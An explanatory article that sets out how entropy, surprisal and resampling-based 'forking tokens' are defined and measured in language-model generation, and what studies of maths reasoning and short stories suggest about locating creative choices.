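# High-entropy and forking tokens as places to study creative choice in language models

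## What are entropy, surprisal and forking tokens?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. Most draws have little effect on the rest of the text, but at a few positions a different draw would have led to a different story, proof or answer. Some researchers look for these positions by finding high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over several candidates. Others look for forking tokens, where swapping one candidate for another changes what follows. The two groups only partly overlap.

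A story has no correct answer, so the points where it could have gone differently are an obvious place to look for something like a creative decision. Whether they are a good place to look depends on what "entropy", "surprisal" and "forking token" mean.

### How a model arrives at the next word

The network's raw output at a position is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

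p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the unlikely ones. At zero, by convention, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. The choice of an early token therefore changes the distribution for every later one. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes generation as a walk down a branching tree, where each token is a choice of branch.

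In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested whether higher temperature makes a model's stories more creative. They gave Llama 2-Chat, an open model, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2, and asked people to judge the stories. Higher temperature was associated with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence, but had no relationship with cohesion or with how typical the text was of a story. The study covered only one older model and one prompt, but the weak result makes sense. Temperature acts on every position alike, including the many where the only alternatives to the expected word are mistakes, so studying choice requires looking at positions individually.

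### Entropy and surprisal

Suppose a model has written "Billy woke up in a" and gives the next word these probabilities: hotel 0.5, spaceship 0.25, cabin 0.125, tent 0.125. (The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a particular token was. It is the negative logarithm of the token's probability:

s(w) = −log₂ p(w)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. "Hotel" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "spaceship" 2 bits, and "cabin" and "tent" 3 bits each.

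Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are before anything has been drawn:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) = Σ p(w) s(w)

The right-hand form shows that entropy is the expected surprisal of the draw. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. The entropy would be zero if the model were certain of "hotel", and 2 bits if the four words were equally likely.

So entropy is a property of the position, and surprisal is a property of the word written there. The two can differ. "Hotel" is the least surprising word available at a fairly uncertain position. Where one word has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the rarer word has a surprisal of 6.6 bits when the sampler draws it. The phrase "high-entropy token" is slightly misleading because the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in another.

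Entropy figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. They depend on temperature. At T = 0.5 the entropy after "Billy woke up in a" falls from 1.75 to about 1.19 bits, and at T = 2 it rises to about 1.94. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Some calculate entropy over only part of the vocabulary. *TreeAdv* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

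The largest differences may come from the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, like the chatbots most people use, has had further training to follow instructions, often guided by human preferences. Yang and colleagues, who call the second kind "aligned", compared the two using the branching factor, which is the average entropy per token converted into an equivalent number of equally likely options. The 1.75 bits above would convert to about 3.4. Across Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included story writing, the further training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the beginning of an output it could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving the sampler almost no choice. The number of high-entropy positions in a story therefore depends heavily on which kind of model wrote it. Because the branching factor is an average, it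 does not show where in the text the remaining uncertainty lies.

### Two meanings of "forking token"

Now suppose the sentence is "Billy woke up on the" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "sofa", 0.25 to "couch", and 0.125 each to "settee" and "divan". The entropy is again 1.75 bits, and "couch" has the same 2 bits of surprisal that "spaceship" had. But all four words name the same piece of furniture, so the story will most likely continue the same way whichever one the sampler draws.

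What separates the two cases is the effect on later text, and Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, build their definition on that effect. They take one generated text, the base path, put a different probable token at some position, and have the model write many new continuations from there, a procedure known as resampling. The shares of different results among the continuations, for instance different endings, form an outcome distribution. A token forks when the outcome distribution for an alternative word w differs from the one for the original word w* by more than a set amount:

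d(o_w, o_w*) > ε

Suppose 90% of the continuations after "hotel" are holiday stories and 10% are science fiction, while after "spaceship" the shares are 5% and 95%. The straight-line distance between (0.90, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.95) is about 1.20, out of a possible 1.41. If the shares are 90% and 10% after "sofa" and 88% and 12% after "couch", the distance is about 0.03. Bigelow and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 in their main analysis, so "hotel" and "spaceship" would count as a fork, but "sofa" and "couch" would not.

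The alternative token has to be probable. Bigelow and colleagues point out that forcing the word "coconut" into almost any story would change it, but that reveals little about what the model was likely to write. They expected most swaps between probable tokens to change a text only superficially. They also suspected that some forks would occur at unremarkable words, so that "woke up in a" might lead to a summer holiday and "woke up in the" to science fiction. This example is conjecture, but in experiments on question answering and arithmetic they found forks at words like "that" and "who" and at an opening bracket.

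Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the same name for something else in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They collected over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and called a token "forking" if the entropy at its position exceeded 0.672, a threshold that only a fifth of the tokens passed. If they used the natural logarithm, this threshold is a little under 1 bit, roughly the entropy of a 60/40 split between two words. Both of Billy's sentences would pass easily. This definition is attractive because entropy can be calculated from probabilities the model has already computed, whereas Bigelow and colleagues had to generate about a million new tokens to examine a single base path.

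Defining forking tokens by high entropy alone has a known weakness. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) object that it flags positions where the candidates mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". *Entropy-Tree* (2026), a method for exploring several lines of reasoning at once, filters out words such as "the" and "it", where the model's uncertainty is mostly about syntax. *TreeAdv* has a list of formatting tokens, such as brackets and white space, and never branches at them, however high the entropy. All three works deal with reasoning tasks, but the same false positives probably occur in fiction, which has at least as many interchangeable words as a financial report.

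Pang and colleagues only partly replace the entropy test with resampling. They first pick the positions with the highest entropy, then check whether swapping the token there changes the final answer. The second step removes positions where the alternatives are just synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch". The procedure can't find forks at low-entropy positions because it never tests them.

Both meanings are still in use. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) defines a forking token by the size of its effect, with an explicit threshold, and *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) follows Bigelow and colleagues by name. In a school arithmetic example from the second paper, a small Llama model's top choice after "There are 4 friends" was a comma, and the solution that followed left the birthday host out of the count. With "invited" in place of the comma, the model counted the host and got the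 right answer. The change came from an intervention on the model's general preference for frequent words, so the example does not isolate the effect of that one token.

From here on, "forking token" has the meaning Bigelow and colleagues gave it. A "high-entropy token" is any token at a position where the entropy is above some threshold, regardless of how the text continues.

### The four combinations

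A position can have high or low entropy and a large or small effect, in any combination. The probabilities in the table are again invented. The words in the top row have the same four probabilities as before. In the bottom row, the first word has probability 0.95 and the second 0.05.

| | Large effect on the story | Small effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy (1.75 bits)** | "Billy woke up in a" hotel / spaceship / cabin / tent | "Billy woke up on the" sofa / couch / settee / divan |
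| **Low entropy (0.29 bits)** | "The doctor told Billy that the tumour was" benign / malignant | "He smiled for the first time in a long" time / while |

An entropy threshold selects the top row. This includes the sofa, which wastes effort but does no harm, and misses the tumour, which may be the most consequential word in the story. Surprisal does no better, since it is 4.3 bits for both "malignant" and "while". A better threshold could not fix this, because entropy and surprisal depend only on the probabilities at one position, while a token's effect depends on all the distributions that come after it, and there is no necessary mathematical link between the two. Whether high entropy tends to mark forks in practice depends on language and on how models learn it, so it has to be measured.

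"Malignant" forks can matter even though each is unlikely, because a text may contain many of them. If a story has twenty positions, each with an independent 5% chance of a word that sends the story in a different direction, the chance of at least one such word is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bigelow and colleagues found that small chances like these accumulated over the texts they examined.

### From a fork to a creative choice

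A creative choice here is a choice among alternatives open to the model that changes the content of the work in a way a reader could notice and judge. Writing "spaceship" instead of "hotel" would count, but writing "couch" instead of "sofa" usually wouldn't. Some readers might count "settee", because it can suggest a social class or period.

The definition draws on a common view of creativity but doesn't require all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that, under what psychologists call the standard definition, a product is creative if it is both new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a meaningless string of letters may be new. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) expresses this as a formula, C = U^α × O^β, where C is creativity, U is usefulness and O is originality. U and O each range from 0 to 1,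 and the exponents add up to 1. If either usefulness or originality is zero, so is the creativity score.

A resampling experiment doesn't measure originality or quality. It can show that "spaceship" leads to different stories from "hotel", but not that any of them is fresh or worth reading, and a boy waking up in a spaceship is not an especially new idea. Even a large distance between outcome distributions doesn't guarantee that a reader would care about the difference. A fork is therefore a candidate for a creative choice, which someone can then judge for originality and quality.

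The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines a person who knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and by luck form a beautiful picture. Gaut holds that this person has not been creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss the case as a leading argument for the view that creativity requires conscious intention. A random draw of "spaceship" at probability 0.25 looks rather like the spilled paint. Bigelow and colleagues similarly suggest that a person who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" would probably not change the story to fit, but a language model might.

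The analogy is limited because the model set the probabilities of the four words, whereas the paint had no part in determining which pictures were likely. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to make a fork creative. Kim and Runco allow for an extended formula with a factor for intention, which they set to zero for any work made purely by a machine. No fork could be creative under that formula, whatever an experiment showed. Pearson and colleagues reject the requirement for intention. They think that calling something creative means inferring that it has an internal organisation capable of producing new, valuable and surprising things, and that intentions are one sign of such an organisation among others.

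That second view leaves something to investigate, but resampling alone cannot show whether it is right. The test on "hotel" and "spaceship" could give the same result whether the network had computed something about the two possible stories or only reflected how often each noun follows "woke up in a".

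## How does resampling find a fork, and what did it find in stories?

Bigelow and colleagues call their resampling procedure Forking Paths Analysis. They ran it on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, using six tasks with correct answers and one story-writing task. The story-writing results are still the most direct evidence on forking tokens in fiction.

The stories came from StoryCloze, a dataset of very short stories that each have one sensible ending and one wrong one. Bigelow and colleagues turned it into a writing task by giving the model a first sentence and two possible last sentences, and asking for a five-sentence story that ended with one of the two, word for word. One story began "Terry loves to swim but he never learned how to dive." It had to end with either "Terry hope to improve." (the grammar is the dataset's) or "Terry has given up swimming."

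### Resampling one story

The model first writes the base path by greedy decoding, and the researchers record the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position. At each position, they then take up to ten of the most probable words, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. They put each word in place and have the model finish the story 30 times. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, classifies every finished story by its ending.

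Suppose Terry's story has reached "Terry hit the water, and his friends", and the model gives "cheered" a probability of 0.75 and "laughed" 0.25. (This sentence and its numbers are invented.) The base path has "cheered". Of the 30 continuations after "cheered", 24 end with Terry hoping to improve and 6 with Terry giving up. After "laughed" the counts are 6 and 24. Each word now has its own outcome distribution:

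o(t, cheered) = (0.8, 0.2)

o(t, laughed) = (0.2, 0.8)

The position as a whole also has an outcome distribution, which is the average over the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w) = 0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.65, 0.35)

So before the model writes the word, the story has a 65% chance of a hopeful ending. Bigelow and colleagues use the distributions for positions in one test and those for single words in another.

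The 5% floor keeps the number of continuations manageable, but it excludes some forks. The word "malignant" in the earlier tumour example, at exactly 5%, would only just qualify. If a new character is about to be named and fifty names each have a probability of 2%, none of them qualifies, however much the name matters later.

### Sudden changes along the text

Once the model has written "cheered", the outcome distribution for that word becomes the distribution at the next position, and the chance of a hopeful ending rises from 65% to about 80%. Over a whole text, these distributions form a curve. A sharp step in the curve marks a word that settled much of the outcome.

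To find the steps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to a single number, its straight-line distance from the distribution at the start of the text:

y(t) = d(o(0), o(t))

A statistical model then fits this series with straight-line segments, each with its own level and slope. The breaks between segments are the change points. Bigelow and colleagues count a text as having a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as no break. This is a Bayes factor above 9, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

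One of their clearest examples is a trivia question involving an American actress born on 19 June 1972. During the first part of the answer, the continuations most often ended with Robin Tunney, the correct answer. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born in a different year. The outcome distribution almost immediately concentrated on Mia Sara and stayed there. Someone who checked the model's confidence only at the end of the answer would have found it close to 100%.

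In texts whose outcomes barely moved, the software tended to treat tiny fluctuations as breaks. To make this happen less often, Bigelow and colleagues added a little random noise to the series and adjusted a noise setting by hand. The share of texts with a change point therefore depends partly on their judgement of what counts as a real change.

### Forks the text did not take

The step from 65% to 80% understates how much was at stake when Terry hit the water. The other word would have made the hopeful ending unlikely, but the base path never went that way. Bigelow and colleagues therefore run a second test, a survival analysis, which compares the outcome distributions of the candidate words directly. For "cheered" and "laughed" the distance is:

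d = √((0.8 − 0.2)² + (0.2 − 0.8)²) = √0.72 ≈ 0.85

The threshold is 0.6, so "laughed" is a forking token. When there are only two possible endings, passing the threshold means that the chance of each ending changes by more than 42 percentage points.

The hazard at a position is the total probability of all the alternatives that fork:

h(t) = Σ p(w), for every w with d(o(t, w), o(t, w*)) > 0.6

Here w* is the base path's word. "Laughed" adds 0.25 to the hazard, and because no other candidate forks, the hazard at this position is 0.25. Survival is then the probability of getting through the whole text without drawing a forking alternative:

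S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

If Terry's story had two positions with a hazard of 0.25 and no hazard elsewhere, survival would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Survival differs from the chance that the story keeps its ending, because a fifth of the continuations are hopeful even after "laughed".

The paper prints a different formula. Both the 2024 preprint and the version that Bigelow and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 define survival as one minus the product of the hazards:

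S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

This must be a mistake. The product of the hazards is the chance of a fork at every position, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one position passes without a fork. In the example with two hazards of 0.25, the survival probability would be 0.75 after the first and 0.94 after the second, when it should fall with each hazard. The survival curves in the paper do fall as the text goes on, so the calculations presumably used the correct form.

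### Few change points, but low survival

Bigelow and colleagues reported these results for GPT-3.5, using about 30 texts for each task:

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Answer multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
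| GSM8k | Solve school maths problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Stories had fewer change points than any other task except CoinFlip, which was so easy for the model that the outcome was usually fixed from the start. But mean survival for stories was only 0.27, meaning that a sampler following the base path had, on average, roughly a 73% chance of drawing at least one word that would have shifted the odds between the two endings by more than 42 points.

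These two results are compatible because they measure different things. When the base path passes a fork, the step in its curve is the difference between the two words' outcome distributions multiplied by the probability of the word not taken. For "laughed", the step is 0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.21. If "laughed" had a probability of only 0.05, the step would shrink to 0.04, which is hard to tell from noise, but the word would still be a forking token. Twenty such positions, as in the earlier calculation, would lower survival to about 0.36 without a visible step. A story's likely ending can therefore stay the same throughout, even if the story passes many small chances of a different one.

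The data fit this explanation. Across all seven tasks, Bigelow and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of change points in a text and its survival. CoinFlip had no change points and lower survival than the stories.

A second reason stories had few change points is that in many of them the outcome distribution drifted gradually from one ending towards the other, which the statistical model treats as a sloping segment and not as a break. Drift was much more common in StoryCloze than in the other tasks. In one such story, Holly asks her brother to put suntan lotion on her back, and he accidentally squirts some in her hair. The two permitted endings had Holly yelling at him or giving him money as compensation, and the odds shifted between them over a series of words rather than at any single word.

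Drift is a problem for studying creative choice at single tokens. A maths solution often has a line that sets a number, and everything after it follows from that number. In a story, details such as a sullen brother and a clumsy hand may each make an angry ending a little more likely. If longer fiction works the same way, some of its most important turns will have no forking token.

### What the story test could measure

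The 7% rate represents two of about 30 stories, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 21%. The true rate for stories is probably still below the 43% for MMLU, but the estimate is too imprecise to say much about stories in general.

The model also didn't always follow the prompt, which asked for five sentences. Of the two stories that Bigelow and colleagues print in full, Terry's has six and Holly's has three.

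A more serious problem is that the analysis recorded only the ending. In the model's version, Terry belly-flops in front of his friends, everyone laughs, and he gives up swimming. If he had instead broken an arm, or quit to take up chess, the last sentence would have been the same and the analysis would have shown no difference, though a reader would certainly notice one. The 7% figure therefore counts only sudden changes in which of two sentences came last, not the many other ways the stories could have diverged.

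The two given endings probably influenced the result in another way. They were in the prompt, so the model could favour one before it wrote a word, much as it did with the coin flips. Writing without given endings might produce more forks, because more can change, or fewer, because a detail that shifts the choice between two given endings may matter less when any ending is allowed.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that researchers could handle open-ended tasks by replacing the two categories with a numerical representation of each text's meaning. The threshold would then also need to change. Suppose a story's continuations spread evenly over ten kinds of ending after one word, and evenly over ten completely different kinds after another. The straight-line distance between the two distributions is only √(20 × 0.1²), or about 0.45, so a threshold of 0.6, which works for two kinds of ending,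 would miss this fork.

### Cost and access

Resampling each text took about a million tokens, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, and the whole study cost about $500. A text of 200 tokens with an average of two candidate words per position, and 30 continuations per candidate, needs 200 × 2 × 30 = 12,000 continuations. At an average of 100 tokens each, they total 1.2 million tokens.

The number of tokens that resampling has to generate grows faster than the length of the text, because a longer text has more positions and each continuation is longer. For a modest short story of 2,000 tokens, the same calculation gives 120 million tokens, a hundred times the earlier figure. This is one reason the existing evidence comes from very short stories.

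Bigelow and colleagues repeated their change-point test with smaller subsets of the 30 continuations and concluded that 10 to 20 would have given similar results with half the compute. But the number of change points found with fewer samples correlated only moderately with the number found with all 30 (the plotted correlations range from 0.54 to 0.71).

The method needs the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position and a way to make the model continue from an exact piece of text, but no access to the model's internals. GPT-3.5 allowed both through a completion interface, which extends whatever text it receives. A chat interface that returns only finished replies makes both steps harder. The researcher can paste in half a story and ask for the rest, but the model is then continuing somebody else's text in a new reply, and its probabilities may differ from those it would have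 midway through its own.

### Later studies

Several researchers have used the method since, mostly on questions with correct answers. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model, mainly to test whether the model's internal activations predict the outcome. Because the method takes so much compute, one experiment used only four examples and another used ten. In one example, the model answered that a bookseller had made a 3% loss, when the correct answer was a 3% profit. The likely outcome shifted sharply when the model wrote that it would calculate "the loss", before it had worked out whether there was one. An informal post on the forum LessWrong, *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples*, also resamples reasoning token by token.

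In the largest follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues tested two open models with 8 billion parameters each on 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 continuations for every candidate word, generating 1.77 billion tokens in total. They resampled one model at every token and the other, which writes much longer reasoning, at every sentence. For two questions, they increased the number of continuations to as many as 1,000. As the number grew, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving smooth outcome curves with a few sharp steps. This supports the original claim that forks exist and suggests that much of the fluctuation between them in earlier, smaller samples was chance.

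Chance also affects the story results, which relied on 30 continuations per word. If each continuation counts equally, the standard error of the difference between two words is at most about 13 percentage points. Chance alone would then rarely produce a difference of 42 points, and noise could not explain a survival rate of 0.27. But the formula that Bigelow and colleagues printed in 2024 also weights each continuation by its own probability. Applied to random samples, this counts probability twice, because likely continuations already turn up more often. A few of the 30 could then outweigh all the others, which would make the results much noisier. The noise calculations in *Forking Fast* assume that continuations count equally. Anyone who repeats the story experiment should count them equally too, and check whether survival is still low.

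*Forking Fast* also describes a way to estimate forks with less computation. A statistical model estimates where change points occur and averages neighbouring positions between them. When the researchers resampled at every fourth token, 30 continuations with this smoothing were about as accurate as 100 without it. At the largest forks, though, the smoothed estimates were slightly less accurate than the raw data. Near forks, the error more than doubled when the gap between tested positions grew from 4 tokens to 16, and at 32 the analysis effectively missed the fork.

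Under human direction, an AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft of the paper. The authors say they have not yet tested whether their results hold for open-ended outcomes. Smoothing may also be less suited to stories, because it relies on outcomes staying flat or changing slowly between a few sharp steps. Averaging neighbouring positions could blur many small forks that lie close together.

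Studies that do resample open-ended stories use much coarser steps. *Echoes in AI* (2025) divides stories into segments and draws alternative continuations from the end of each one. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) is larger, with 3,500 stories and ten versions of four kinds of model. It cuts each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and draws five continuations from each cut. This is enough for its purpose, which is to compare the themes and emotions that different models tend to produce. But if the continuations change between two cuts, any of the words in between could have caused the change. Five continuations also give only a very rough estimate of how often each outcome follows a single cut.

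*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* comes closest to a fork test on an open-ended story. It prompts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse and compares the stories that follow from different openings. It classifies each story by the nurse's gender and the kind of relationship, rather than by its last line. When the opening didn't specify a gender, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. An opening that made the nurse female changed little. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples.

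The experiment shows that a small early difference can change the content of a freely written story, but it covers only one prompt and compares selected openings. No one appears to have run a full Forking Paths Analysis on a freely written story, testing every position and weighting every alternative by its probability.

The nurse stories also complicate Bigelow and colleagues' guess that a model might change its story to fit an accidental "hole". After an opening that mentioned the "nurse and his partner", Claude sometimes twisted the sentence to make the nurse a woman, rather than changing the story to fit "his".

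## Does high entropy mark the places where a text forks?

Calculating entropy takes far less compute than estimating an outcome distribution, so if high entropy reliably marked forking tokens, researchers could skip most of the resampling. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Wang and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning. Nearly all the later evidence, for and against, also comes from reasoning tasks and small open models, so its implications for stories are uncertain.

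### The case for entropy

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students. Just over half of the tokens in its reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was practically certain of them. A fifth exceeded 0.672. The tokens with the lowest average entropy mostly completed something the model had already begun, such as a word or a mathematical expression. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose", which often start a new step or change the direction of an argument. The text might well fork at such words, although "thus" can also introduce the only conclusion that follows.

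A further test varied the temperature separately for positions above and below the entropy threshold of 0.672. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the low-entropy positions could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at the high-entropy positions gave far better results.

Some of this contrast follows from how temperature works. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, halving the temperature changes them to about 69% and 31%, so roughly one draw in eleven comes out differently. If the split is 99% to 1%, halving the temperature changes only one draw in a hundred. Doubling it raises the rarer word to about 9%, and at most such positions the rarer word is a mistake. The experiment shows that high-entropy positions matter to accuracy as a group, but not that any particular one is a fork.

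The most striking result came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. The model is then updated to make the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. Wang and colleagues compared the usual method, which updates the model on every token, with a version that used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table gives the percentage accuracy after training on all tokens, then on the top 20%.

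| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did not harm the smallest model and helped the larger ones. Training on only the other 80% made results much worse. The larger models also wrote longer solutions after training on the high-entropy tokens (about 7,200 tokens on average for the 32B model, up from 5,800), which may account for some of the gain.

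The training result has another possible explanation that doesn't depend on forks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that the update to a word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Averaged over draws, 1 − p becomes 1 − Σp², which is 0.02 for a 99/1 split and 0.48 for a 60/40 split. The same reward therefore produces an update about 24 times as large, on average, at the more uncertain position. Low-entropy tokens are therefore hard to change with this kind of training, even when much depends on them.

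He and colleagues also ran training experiments on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. When they used only correct solutions, training on tokens with below-average entropy took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on tokens with above-average entropy. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on a fifth of all tokens helps, but both results could also occur if most of the high-entropy tokens had no effect on the answer.

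### Why entropy is only an upper limit

The link between entropy and forking can be stated exactly. Let W be the word the model is about to draw and O the outcome, for example which ending the story gets. The mutual information between them is the amount by which learning the word reduces uncertainty about the ending, on average:

I(W; O) = H(O) − H(O | W)

Here H(O) is the entropy of the ending before the draw, and H(O | W) is the average entropy that remains after it. Mutual information can also be written in terms of the outcome distributions that resampling produces:

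I(W; O) = Σ p(w) · KL(o(t, w) ‖ o(t))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. So the mutual information is the average distance between each word's outcome distribution and the position's overall one, weighted by how likely the word is. It is symmetric, which means that the word and the ending can trade places:

I(W; O) = H(W) − H(W | O) ≤ H(W)

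The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, H(W | O), can't be negative. So, on average, a token can't carry more information about the outcome than the entropy at its position. Adapting work by Arumugam and colleagues, He and colleagues state this limit for tokens and rewards, and stress that high entropy allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one.

Three invented cases show what the limit allows. The last column is the distance that the resampling test compares with its threshold of 0.6.

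| Choice | Entropy | Information about the ending | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coin came up" heads / tails, 50/50, and the ending depends entirely on the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.41 |
| "He picked up" a / the, 50/50, with no effect on the ending | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| "The tumour was" benign / malignant, 95/5, and the ending depends entirely on the diagnosis | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 1.41 |

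The coin and the article have the same entropy, but only the coin is a fork. The tumour example has a low average effect because the model writes "benign" 95% of the time, and that word carries only 0.07 bits of information. "Malignant" carries 4.32 bits, so the average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.29 bits. A large average effect therefore requires high entropy, but an unlikely word can have a large effect without it when drawn. The definition of a forking token compares words one at a time, so "malignant" qualifies as easily as "tails".

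Most forks will be less absolute than these. In the earlier diving story, "cheered" had a probability of 0.75 and "laughed" 0.25, and the chance of a hopeful ending was 80% after "cheered" and 20% after "laughed". The entropy of the word choice is 0.81 bits. Learning the word reduces the uncertainty about the ending from 0.93 bits to 0.72, so only 0.21 of the 0.81 bits concern the ending. "Laughed" is still a forking token, but the threshold used by Wang and colleagues would miss it, because the entropy at its position is 0.56 in natural-log units, below their 0.672.

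A lower threshold would be safer. Any position where an alternative to the most likely word has a probability of at least 5%, the minimum in the resampling procedure, has an entropy of at least 0.29 bits (0.20 nats). Researchers could skip every position below that level without missing any fork the procedure can find. In the reasoning text from Qwen3-8B, this would rule out more than half of the tokens, so entropy works well for narrowing the search.

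It is much less use for deciding which of the remaining positions matter, partly because there is so little information about the outcome to go round. *IAPO*'s account of how this information is divided makes the point clear. *IAPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason in fewer tokens, relies on the chain rule of information theory:

I(O; whole text) = Σ I(O; token | all earlier tokens)

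Most of the entropy in a text must be irrelevant to which of a few outcomes occurs. The information the whole text carries about the outcome is the sum of what each token adds, and if a story has only two possible endings, that sum can't exceed 1 bit. A 200-token story with an average entropy of half a bit per token has 100 bits in total, so at least 99 of them must concern other things, such as the setting, dialogue and wording. Sorting stories into 16 kinds instead of two would raise the maximum to only 4 bits.

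A word can also settle the direction of a text when the entropy at its position is close to zero. *Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), a blog post by a computer science student, compares a 3-billion-parameter model with a larger one on over 300,000 tokens of hard maths problems. At a cluster of positions, the small model gave almost all its probability to one word, while the larger model gave very different probabilities. These positions were more common in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and some were at words such as "To" and "First", which can open a line of reasoning. Cui didn't resample, so the words may not have caused the errors. They also wouldn't count as forking tokens if the small model had no probable alternative.

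### What else high entropy picks up

If most high-entropy tokens are not forks, they may have another function. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 20% result, studied what these tokens do in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful maths solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occurred in many different solutions. They counted every token in the remaining phrases, such as "let's consider the case", as a planning token.

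Most planning tokens had high entropy (here, the top 30%), but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the rest were variations in phrasing or calculation that left the overall approach unchanged.

The second figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. Suppose they make up 4% of a text, and 60% of them have high entropy, compared with 30% of all tokens. Then high-entropy planning tokens make up 2.4% of the text, which is only 8% of its high-entropy tokens. So entropy is related to a token's function, but someone who used it to find planning tokens would get at least nine false positives for each correct one.

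Planning tokens aren't necessarily forks either. A model that doesn't write "let's consider the case" may consider the same case anyway, and a slip in arithmetic can change the answer. The study didn't resample, so it can't show how many tokens of either kind affected the outcome.

The same team found that raising entropy doesn't necessarily add useful variety. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for higher entropy at every token, it scored 57.4% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute the lower score to extra variation in the many tokens that have nothing to do with strategy.

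Methods that explore several solutions at once, or train on the uncertain parts of a solution, often filter out high-entropy tokens that look unimportant. *ARES* (2025), a training method for models that reason about images as well as text, counts a token only if its entropy is in the top 5% and it appears on a fixed list of words such as "but", "however" and "therefore". *Entropy-Tree* filters out words like "the" and "it" using attention weights, which measure how strongly the network draws on each earlier token. It branches only if the leading candidate has a large enough weight on some earlier token. *TreeAdv* excludes formatting and branches only at the first high-entropy position after certain punctuation marks or line breaks.

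These filters could easily discard real forks, because some forks found by resampling occur at brackets and function words. It is also hard to see what word list would suit fiction, where the word that matters might be a name, a place or an ordinary verb.

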